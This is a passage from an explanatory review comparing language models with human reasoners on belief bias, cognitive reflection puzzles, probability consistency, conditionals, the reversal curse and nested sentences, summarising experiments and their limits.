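To test whether the overlap affects answers, the researchers changed a model's internal activity while it ran. Adding the truth direction in certain late layers could turn a verdict of "invalid" into "valid", and adding the validity direction could make the model call a false statement true. They also subtracted the average activity for judging truth from the average for judging validity, and used the difference to steer Qwen2.5-32B away from relying on plausibility. This reduced its content effect from 34.8 to 7.2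 points and slightly raised its accuracy.

This is good evidence that the overlap contributes to the bias, but it's less clear what the overlap represents. "Valid" and "true" are both ways of saying that something is right, so the shared part might be a general signal of approval. The control tasks show that the model doesn't represent every two-way choice the same way, but neither task involves judging whether something is correct.

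Chain-of-thought reasoning reduced the bias without significantly reducing the overlap. Writing out the reasoning seems to let a model compensate for the connection between truth and validity without removing it.

### A competition to remove the bias

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, made this bias the subject of Task 11 in 2026. Entrants built systems to judge syllogisms in English and other languages, in some parts with irrelevant premises added. In the parts that asked only about validity, the score combined accuracy with the measured content effect:

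$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{content effect})}$$

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on syllogisms with abstract placeholders instead of real things. It reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15 points. Its score, calculated as accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), was 44.9.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect 100 on the basic English task. Their system used a language model and pattern matching to reduce each syllogism to its form, then looked up that form in a table of the 24 valid forms. The table is complete, so the remaining difficulty is reading the sentences correctly. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), a language model extracted the form and a logic program checked it. The language model misread "There are no humans that are not made of glass" to mean that no humans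 are made of glass, so the program rejected a valid argument.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tested reading and reasoning separately and more directly. A small Qwen model that judged English syllogisms by itself was right 84% of the time. When the model only translated the syllogisms into logical formulas and a theorem prover judged them, accuracy rose to 96%. When the model was given the formulas and judged them itself, accuracy was 79%. This model could usually translate an argument into logical form but was much worse at judging whether the conclusion followed.

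The official ranking does not reliably show which systems had the least belief bias, because the test had only 191 questions and a few random errors could look like a content effect. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that a system with 98% accuracy and no bias would show an average content effect of 2.3 points, enough to cut its score to less than half the maximum. By the same scoring formula, a single error would lower a perfect 100 to about 58. Only four entries on the basic task had a content effect significantly different from that expected of an unbiased system.

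Much like Poddar and colleagues' measure, this one also does not separate belief bias from a general tendency to answer "invalid". When Akinfaderin and Diallo let the logic program decide every case, their system recognised about 98% of invalid arguments but only 52% of valid ones. Believability changed these rates by less than four points, yet the official content effect was 26.3.

### Does a shared bias mean a shared process?

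Belief bias alone is weak evidence that models and people reason alike, because very different methods can produce it. A program that ignored the premises and accepted every true conclusion would show the strongest possible belief bias without reasoning at all.

The correlations on individual questions are more informative, but conclusions vary in believability even within a condition, and any solver that relies on believability would tend to do worse on the same arguments. Neutral syllogisms avoid this problem, so the shared fallacies in Eisape and colleagues' study are the best evidence for a common process.

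A follow-up analysis compared the models with mReasoner, a program that simulates one theory of how people solve syllogisms. The program represents a few individuals who fit the premises, draws a conclusion from them and sometimes searches for a counterexample. Larger PaLM 2 models answered more like versions of the program that often search for counterexamples, even when the analysis included only the models' errors. But the comparison assumes that the models use strategies like the program's, so it can't prove that they do.

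Models could instead acquire the same errors from text. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model might copy the faulty arguments people write, or might learn to rely on believability because most of the text it has to predict is believable. People may rely on it for a similar reason, since believable conclusions are usually true in everyday life. Bertolazzi and colleagues add that most valid arguments in print start from true premises, so a model has few chances to learn that a valid argument can have a false conclusion.

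Simple copying doesn't explain all the results. PaLM 2 solved syllogisms that most people get wrong, and models made the classic card error less often than people did, though the internet also contains plenty of correct explanations of that task. Learning from mostly believable text explains belief bias without requiring a human-like process, and it is consistent with the differences between models and people on the card task. None of these studies tested this explanation properly, which would require training models on texts with different mixtures of true and false conclusions and comparing their biases.

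Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost none of the bias, so a model can learn from human writing without keeping this human error. Some of the bias may still remain, because a test that lets a model reason before answering can miss it. Qwen3-14B had almost no bias when it reasoned in writing but a clear bias when it had to answer immediately.

Extra thinking may also help models and people on different kinds of problems. In the card selection task, chain-of-thought reasoning helped strong models most with arbitrary and nonsense rules, which reduced the effect of content. Slower people did better mainly on realistic rules, so the effect of content was larger among them. This contrast may be specific to the card task, because borderline evidence suggested that slower people did better on syllogisms when belief and logic conflicted.

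As models lose the bias, they become better at logic but less useful as stand-ins for human participants. Eisape and colleagues included a perfectly logical solver in their comparison, and its answers correlated relatively weakly with people's because it made none of their mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro now performs close to that solver on simple syllogisms, so psychologists who want to predict which invalid arguments people will accept might do better with an older model.

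## Cognitive reflection puzzles and altered versions of famous puzzles

A bat and a ball cost a dollar and ten cents together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs b cents, the bat costs b + 100, so:

$$b + (b + 100) = 110 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2b = 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = 5$$

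The question belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Almost anyone who checks "10 cents" can see that it's wrong, so psychologists usually treat that answer as a sign of fast, automatic thinking (System 1) rather than slow, effortful thinking (System 2). The inference isn't certain, since a person can think hard and still get the sum wrong. Researchers can directly control part of a language model's reasoning by asking for written steps or forbidding them.

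### Early tests of GPT-3

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve classic psychology problems. It solved six and made typical human mistakes on the other six, including all three questions from the cognitive reflection test. The model had probably seen many of these problems in training, which may explain why its answers look so human.

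GPT-3 gave stranger answers when the puzzles were slightly changed. When the question said that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, instead of the ball, it still answered 10 cents. In a card selection task with the rule that a vowel must have an even number on the other side, it correctly chose A and 7 from "A, K, 4, and 7". When the same cards were listed as "4, 7, A, and K", it chose A and K. In a problem where 85% of a city's taxis were green and 15% were blue, GPT-3 gave a 20% probability that a taxi in an accident was black. A person in a hurry might miss the misprint about the bat, but the answer about the black taxi is hard to explain as a human slip. These are single answers to single prompts, so they don't show how often GPT-3 failed like this.

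*Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 often made the same mistakes as people on cognitive reflection puzzles even when the numbers were changed, so the mistakes didn't depend on the exact original wording.

### Human-like errors that came and went

The largest test of this kind used 150 new reflection questions, 50 modelled on each of the three originals. In one question, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs a dollar more, so the camera costs 20 cents, not 40. In another, seven people take seven hours to tailor seven jackets, so four people need seven hours to tailor four. In a third, a bat colony doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, so the cave is half full on day 59, not day 30.

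In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave these questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They also gave 500 people one question of each type each, and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help.

| Solver | Correct | Tempting answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
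| GPT-3 Babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 Davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The earliest and smallest models mostly failed to understand the questions. GPT-1 answered the cave question with "a lot". Their correct answers seem to have been accidental, because nearly all were to questions like the one about jackets, where repeating the most frequent number gives the right answer. The rise in human-like errors among larger models was partly a sign of progress, because a model has to understand the cave question fairly well before it can make the mistake of halving 60.

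Size probably doesn't explain why the errors then disappeared. OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training Davinci-003 further for conversation, so the two are likely about the same size. But unlike the older models, ChatGPT tended to write out its reasoning.

To test how much writing out steps mattered, the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to Davinci-003's prompts. Its correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, and its tempting but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. Other errors rose from 15% to 43% because many of its attempts at algebra went wrong. The researchers then told the ChatGPT models to give only the shortest possible answer. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right and ChatGPT-3.5's score didn't change significantly, so most of ChatGPT's advantage remained without written steps.

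**Memory is harder to rule out.** New questions prevent a model from recalling the exact answer, but it could still recall a formula, since each type has a simple one. For the cave, it is the total time minus one day. For the potato and camera, it is the total minus the difference, divided by two. Davinci-003 picked up these formulas when the researchers put solved examples in the prompt. Its score rose from 2% to 92% on the jacket type after two examples, from 12% to 92% on the cave type after seven, and from 0% to 78% on the potato type after 30. The researchers leave open the possibility that ChatGPT learned the same formulas in training.

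For their preprint, Hagendorff and colleagues also wrote 50 semantic illusions, which are questions with a hidden false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. When a model missed the false assumption, the researchers checked separately that it could get the relevant fact right. Davinci-003 missed the false assumption in 72% of the illusions and people in 64%, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly. No formula solves these questions, so memorised formulas are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

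In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned the 150 reflection questions into multiple choice and tested Jev, a 2026 model that rates listed options without writing any reasoning. Jev got 99% right. It also got 96% right on versions where the tempting answer was correct, so it wasn't just avoiding obvious answers. Multiple choice is easier, because a solver can check each option against the question. The questions have also been public for years. Jev did much worse when a different shortcut was wrong. In simple two-player games where the move with the best average payoff was a mistake, it chose correctly 33% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers told it the opponent's move, it scored 98%.

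### When the famous answer is wrong

A model can also fail by giving the answer to a famous puzzle when the question has changed. In the original reflection test, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and 100 machines also take 5 minutes to make 100 widgets. An altered version could ask how long 100 people take to walk 100 miles together if 5 people take 5 hours to walk 5 miles together. The answer is 100 hours, because the group walks at one mile an hour regardless of its size. In the original, 100 is the tempting wrong answer, while repeating the original's correct answer of 5 here would mean that everyone walks at 20 miles an hour.

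*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) altered famous puzzles by replacing people who work together with people who walk together. Claude 3's accuracy fell from 62% to 22%. Across the models, 52.8% of the wrong answers came from applying the original problem's method. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same failure on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants.

Psychologists call the ability to suppress a habitual response inhibitory control, and Song and colleagues list it among models' weaknesses. A model facing an altered puzzle needs it to reject an answer that appeared many times in its training data, just as people need it to reject "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem.

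The riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues is more informative because it tested people too. Each participant answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. The researchers discarded answers to riddles that participants already knew. They couldn't do this for the models, and the model with the best recall could complete 43% of the genuine riddles almost word for word. So on the genuine riddles, people had to work out the answer, while the models may have remembered it. This difference can't explain why people outscored the models on the altered riddles, where remembering the original answer didn't help.

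Among the nine models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop in accuracy. It correctly took most of the altered riddles literally, while every other model treated more than a third of them as trick questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had two of the largest drops, so newer models weren't necessarily less vulnerable with extended reasoning off.

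### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

When Nezhurina and colleagues introduced their sibling problem, it had no famous answer for models to repeat. For example, if Alice has four sisters and one brother, her brother has 4 + 1 = 5 sisters. The usual wrong answer is four, which leaves out Alice.

Averaged over four choices of numbers and several prompts, GPT-4o got 65% right and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most other models stayed below 20%. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the averages, although the word "she" already gave that information. Even with this hint, GPT-4o's scores depended on the numbers:

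| Sisters | Brothers | Right answer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 7 | much lower |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | close to 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | much lower |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | close to 100% |

In both easy cases, the brothers outnumber the sisters and the answer is small. Four cases are too few to tell which feature matters, if either does. Models did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, so the difficulty wasn't simply counting Alice as a girl. Taking the most common of many answers wouldn't fix the problem, because in the hard cases the most common answer was wrong.

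The problem soon became a test of contamination too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released after the researchers had published the problem, was almost always right on three of the four choices of numbers. It did far worse on a similar problem in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the model must say how many brothers Alice has (seven, including Bob). To see whether training on the original could produce this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on examples of the original problem. The model became almost perfect on most versions of the original but still did poorly on the question about Bob. This shows that such training can raise a model's score without giving it the general skill, though it doesn't prove that Claude had trained on the problem.

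Reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 did better, but their scores still varied widely when the numbers in a puzzle changed. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 fell from nearly 100% to 20%. On a harder puzzle about two overlapping groups of colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini scored above 90% when Alice had one female colleague and below 10% when she had six. Nezhurina and colleagues call the original problem easy for adults and "arguably even children", but they give no human scores. Such scores would be especially useful for the harder puzzle, because people might also make more mistakes with some numbers than others. These models are also nearly two years old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

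### When written reasoning makes answers worse

People who take longer over reflection questions are more likely to get them right. But on some other tasks, putting thoughts into words makes people do worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six such tasks and tested models with and without a chain of thought. GPT-4o's results show how much the effect varied:

| Task | Why thinking can hurt people | Without steps | With steps |
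|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters follows hidden rules | The pattern is hard to put into words | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Match two pictures of the same face | Words lose fine visual detail | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles | People look for a general rule despite exceptions | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes |
| Spot a contradiction | Explaining it away makes it harder to notice | 53.2% | 93.9% |
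| Match the water levels of two tilted cups | Imagining the movement works better than words | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best of four apartments | There are too many details to remember | 80% | 87% |

The contradiction score is for one of three sets of sentences, and the apartment score is for choices with a clear winner.

Models did worse on the first three tasks when they wrote out their steps. Seven of the eight models tested both ways did worse on the letter strings, and all six did worse on the faces, although one of those drops was not statistically significant. The largest reported drop, 36.3 points on the letter strings, is between GPT-4o without steps and o1-preview, a reasoning model. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two models, so GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points is better evidence of the effect of writing out steps.

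The vehicle task shows most clearly how writing out reasoning steps can lower accuracy. One feature predicted the right label for 80% of the vehicles, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a solver could memorise the labels. Without written steps, GPT-4o usually labelled all ten vehicles correctly by the second or third pass. With them, it stayed at about eight, the score that the general rule would give. People who try to explain the labels also tend to rely on the general rule.

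On the other three tasks, Liu and colleagues expected no such harm from step-by-step reasoning, because the models either lacked an ability people use or didn't share a human limit. For example, people had seen the apartment details for one second each, while the models could reread them. In the 2025 conference version, Liu and colleagues describe the effects on these three tasks as mixed. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model at spotting contradictions without step-by-step reasoning, but on one set of sentences its score fell from 73% to 68% when it reasoned step by step.

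Their rule is that written reasoning should hurt a model on tasks where thinking hurts people, if the model and people share the same limitation. The rule is useful for finding failures but hard to apply in advance. On the contradiction task, part of the explanation was that most models already scored too close to chance to get much worse, which the researchers could learn only by testing the models. The researchers also took the human results from older experiments, some with different procedures, so the sizes of the human and model effects aren't comparable.

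Newer models still don't always benefit from more reasoning. In *BrainBench*, extended thinking improved answers to questions about social intent but worsened answers to some questions about physics and ambiguous wording. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Question difficulty might explain some of that fall, since harder questions can lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that limiting the length of reasoning reduced errors on questions about other people's beliefs, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of those errors.

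## Logical consistency between linked answers

Researchers needed to know the right answers to mark the puzzles so far. They can also find errors without an answer key by asking linked questions, because some sets of answers can't all be right. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%, at least one number is wrong whether or not it rains, because the two must add up to 100%. Logical consistency is agreement among answers to linked questions, whether or not each answer is true.

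Logical consistency is different from giving the same answer twice. A forecaster who always gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain is repeatable but inconsistent, because the two should add up to 100%. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as when someone gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails. But Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, cite a proof that for any inconsistent set of answers, some consistent set is closer to the truth. For the forecaster, 60% and 40% would have a smaller squared error whether or not it rains.

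### Three rules of probability

Write P(A) for the probability that A is true, and let "A or B" include the case where both are. Three rules then follow:

- P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). Every cold, rainy day is a rainy day.
- P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. Adding the rainy days to the cold days counts the cold, rainy ones twice, so taking them away once leaves the days that are rainy, cold or both.

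Say someone judges that a random day in England has a 0.6 chance of being rainy, 0.5 of being cold, 0.4 of being both and 0.8 of being at least one. Each number looks reasonable, and the first rule holds. The third doesn't:

$$0.6 + 0.5 - 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.1$$

If the first three numbers are right, the last should be 0.7. But raising the chance of rain to 0.7 would also fix the sum, so we can tell from the rule that at least one number is wrong, but not which one.

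People break the first rule in the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1983. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Wording may explain part of it, since "bank teller" can sound like "bank teller who isn't a feminist" next to the longer option, and a person who reads it that way hasn't broken any rule.

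### Human-like deviations in older models

The Linda problem is a poor test for models because it appears in their training data. Zhu and Griffiths instead wrote 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, such as Greece leaving the EU. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 for the probability of each event and of several combinations, one question at a time, and told the models to reply with only a number. They then combined the answers into eight sums that should all equal zero if the answers follow probability theory.

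In earlier experiments with people, the average error depended on how many terms a sum adds and how many it subtracts. The average was close to zero when the sum added and subtracted the same number of terms, as in the third rule above. It was clearly positive when the sum added one more term than it subtracted, and about twice as large when it added two more. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger model in each family deviated less, but no model was fully consistent.

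A theory called the Bayesian Sampler explains the human pattern. According to this theory, people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases, then pull the result towards the middle because a few cases are weak evidence. In one simple version, a person judging the chance of rain imagines eight days, adds one invented rainy day and one invented dry day, and reports the share that are rainy. Someone who imagines no rainy days therefore answers 1/10, not zero. On average, a person whose underlying belief is θ reports 0.8θ + 0.1.

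Suppose the underlying beliefs are consistent, with a 0.5 chance of A, 0.5 of B and 0.3 of both. The reported numbers then give these totals:

| Sum that should be zero | Extra added terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.34 − 0.66 = 0 |
| P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.5 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.1 |
| P(A but not B) + P(B but not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 0.26 + 0.26 + 0.34 − 0.66 = 0.2 |

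Every answer includes the same extra 0.1, which cancels only when the sum adds as many answers as it subtracts. The deviations are largest for a person who imagines no cases and answers 0.5 to everything. They are then 0.5 when the sum has one unmatched term and 1 when it has two.

The theory also predicts that repeated answers vary most near 0.5 and least near 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times and found this pattern in the models too. They suggest that training a model to predict the next word makes it do something like the Bayesian Sampler's calculation.

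This is weak evidence that models and people judge probabilities in the same way. Anything that pulls answers towards the middle produces the first pattern, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people misread some of their imagined cases, fits the results equally well. All four models were also trained to predict the next word, so the experiment can't show that this training is the cause. The simple version above also doesn't explain the Linda problem, because it keeps probabilities in the right order on average, so a combination would be judged more likely than one of its parts only by chance.

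### Consistency in current models

The best recent models come close to full consistency, even on a harder rule. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether a model's probability for an event matches the average over the possible explanations, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One is a newspaper that may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the information it gets. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the paper is careful, 0.114 that the plant closes if it is, and 0.374 that the plant closes if it isn't. The overall chance of closure must then be:

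$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Each question went to the model in a separate conversation, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Across 90 such comparisons, the direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which separates unstable answers from inconsistent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, equivalent to about 6 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Much of Gemini's inconsistency remained under all three wordings, so asking again wouldn't remove it.

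Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to rate a claim with several parts too high relative to those parts, the same direction as the Linda error. Gemini erred in the opposite direction, so these models don't share one human-like bias. Potash didn't test people on the same items.

In every model, answers with a large gap had two to five times the error of consistent ones, so a large gap is a sign that an answer may be wrong, even when the correct answer is unknown. Part of this link is automatic, because two numbers that disagree can't both be right. Longer reasoning didn't make answers more consistent. The two most consistent models wrote the least, about 400 to 500 tokens per answer, compared with almost 17,000 for DeepSeek.

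### Gathering evidence and using it

Probability theory also determines how much a belief should change when new evidence arrives. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, studied this with a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the odd one out. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being it. If the first press shows red, the chance for that button rises to:

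$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.375$$

Forty-six people played 100 games each and named the right button about 61% of the time. The best model did about as well, and a perfect player would be right 67.8% of the time. To see where players went wrong, the researchers kept each player's presses but replaced the final choice with the best one for that evidence. People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion. Eight reasoning models, set to reason at length, lost an average of 5.1 points through their presses and 2.9 through their conclusions.

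The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button is most likely to be the odd one. Reasoning models were good at naming that button at the end of the game but pressed it less often than people did during play. This suggests their choices didn't fully reflect what they could infer from the evidence. However, the players never stated probabilities, so the game doesn't directly test consistency.

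### What people mean by "if"

Researchers have to know how a person or model interpreted two questions before they can call the answers inconsistent. This is especially difficult with "if". In textbook logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. The card selection task requires this reading.

People often infer more from an "if" sentence than the textbook definition of "if" supports. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" normally means that you won't get the money otherwise. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" normally means that the pizza is there whether you're hungry or not. Both readings are sensible guesses about what the speaker means. Someone who planned to pay you anyway would have little reason to mention the lawn, and your hunger doesn't affect whether there is pizza in the oven. Treating the two sentences differently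 is therefore not a contradiction, and it is an error only if the task is to say what strictly follows from the words.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared these readings in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, testing 313 people and 25 models. In the critical questions, the "if" part was false. For example, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but he didn't mow it. The question was whether, based on what Mary said, he got the money. The table shows how often people and two of the models gave the everyday answer.

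| | Lawn type | Pizza type |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook answer | can't tell | can't tell |
| Everyday answer | no | yes |
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |

On control questions, where the "if" part was true, models did as well as people. On the critical questions, most models interpreted "if" the same way for both types. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed textbook logic. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if", which gives the everyday answer about the lawn but not about the pizza.

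Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout, Kimi K2 and OLMo 2 came closest to human accuracy. Llama 3.3 scored highest, at 83% including the control questions, but its separate results in the table bear little resemblance to people's. Language made almost no difference, and reasoning models did no better than others.

Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle the logic of "if" well but struggle with what speakers imply. The results support this as a description of how models differed from people, but the scoring makes the textbook answer look like a mistake. A reader could reasonably say that Mary's promise doesn't settle whether Paul got €50, yet the researchers sorted models' answers only into true and false, while they sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined. People also disagreed about the pizza questions, where 43% of their answers weren't the expected "yes", so models had no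 single human reading to match. The researchers ran the models in October and November 2025, so the results don't cover the newest ones.

### Facts learned in one direction

Some linked questions depend on the same fact. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a language model trained on "A is B" often can't give A when asked about B.

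They invented celebrities so that no model could already know the facts. One was Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave the name first and 30 that gave the description first, each in 30 phrasings that kept the order. To show the model that such sentences can be turned round, they added 30 facts about other people in both orders. New questions then tested each one-way fact in both directions:

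| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

An answer counted only if it matched exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two cells where the answer is a name, 96.7% and 0.0%. In the reverse direction, the model didn't give the right name a higher probability than a random name. Larger models and more training sentences didn't help.

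When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt instead, GPT-3 reversed it almost every time, so the model could make the inference but had trouble recalling a fact from training. The usual explanation is that models learn from left to right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A, but not A after B.

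In the experiment's best-known example, which uses real people, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when asked for her son. It named a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker than that from the training experiment because the researchers reversed only the pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, which favoured that direction. GPT-4's developers may also have trained it not to identify private individuals. However, earlier Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

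People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as extreme as the one they found in language models. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, people and monkeys learned to match a sound with a picture, or one picture with another, in a fixed order. When a pair was mismatched, brain scans showed signs of surprise in people whichever order it came in, but in monkeys only when it came in the order they had learned. Neither study gave people the training that GPT-3 received, so the difference between people and models remains hard to measure.

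Later experiments show when the reversal curse appears and how to reduce it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the celebrity experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash and multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below chance, because it always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence, a habit that explains part of the failure. The model did better than chance on reversals when the facts were part of a larger set of related facts. For instance, if it had learned that birds include eagles, other facts about eagles could help it work out that eagles are birds.

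Changing the training text also helps. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their ability to reverse facts. *On the generalization of language models* instead has a model write out the reversed facts before training, and the researchers add them to the training data. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training models on facts in both orders largely removed the reversal gap.

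The gap between direct and reversed questions is much smaller for real facts, perhaps because they often appear online in both orders. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. Extended reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. When models chose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones.

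Calderon and colleagues conclude that models encode the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. The multiple-choice result doesn't fully support this, because a model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club can recall where each listed band first played, which uses only the direction it learned. Extended reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model generate candidates and check them.

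A model that answers correctly in both directions may still store each direction as a separate fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, which had largely removed the reversal curse. The models could answer a reversed question only if training had made them predict the name it asks for. Measurements inside the models suggested that they stored "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate entries.

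## Nested sentences and the conditions of a fair comparison

Unequal test conditions can reverse the result of a comparison between people and models. A clear case is a dispute about sentences in which one clause interrupts another:

- The keys that the man holds are rusty.
- The boy that the cat the dog scared liked laughed.

Linguists call this centre-embedding. In the first sentence, the clause "that the man holds" separates "the keys" from their verb. The second sentence has one such clause inside another, and means that the dog scared the cat, the cat liked the boy, and the boy laughed.

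Researchers test whether a reader has followed the structure by checking which verb the reader expects. After "The keys that the man holds", the right verb is "are", but a reader who matches each verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". In the longer sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the inner verb is also difficult, because "holds" has to match "man" but the nouns on both sides of "man" are plural.

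### Where models failed and students did better

Yair Lakretz and colleagues began with recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) examined 20 such networks trained on Italian Wikipedia. Only a few of each network's 1,300 units kept track of whether a distant subject was singular or plural. When the researchers switched off the two most important, average accuracy fell to chance on sentences in which a singular noun followed a plural subject.

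Such a small number of units could reliably track only one subject at a time. The researchers predicted that a network already tracking "keys" would lose track of "man" unless the inner verb came immediately after it. In the longer sentences, when one subject was singular and the other plural, the main network they tested did worse than chance on the inner verb because it usually matched the verb to the outer subject.

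They then tested 61 Italian psychology students. The students also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they did better than chance even on the hardest inner verbs. The evidence for this better-than-chance result was weak (p = 0.028; people who were only guessing would do at least this well about 3% of the time).

In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues repeated the test with transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. Four sizes of GPT-2 made almost no errors on the inner verb of short sentences. When three words were added, such as "near the cabinets", their accuracy fell below chance on sentences where a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. The researchers concluded that the models' handling of syntax was brittle compared with people's.

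However, the students and the models had taken very different tests:

| | Students | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Look for errors in grammar or meaning | None |
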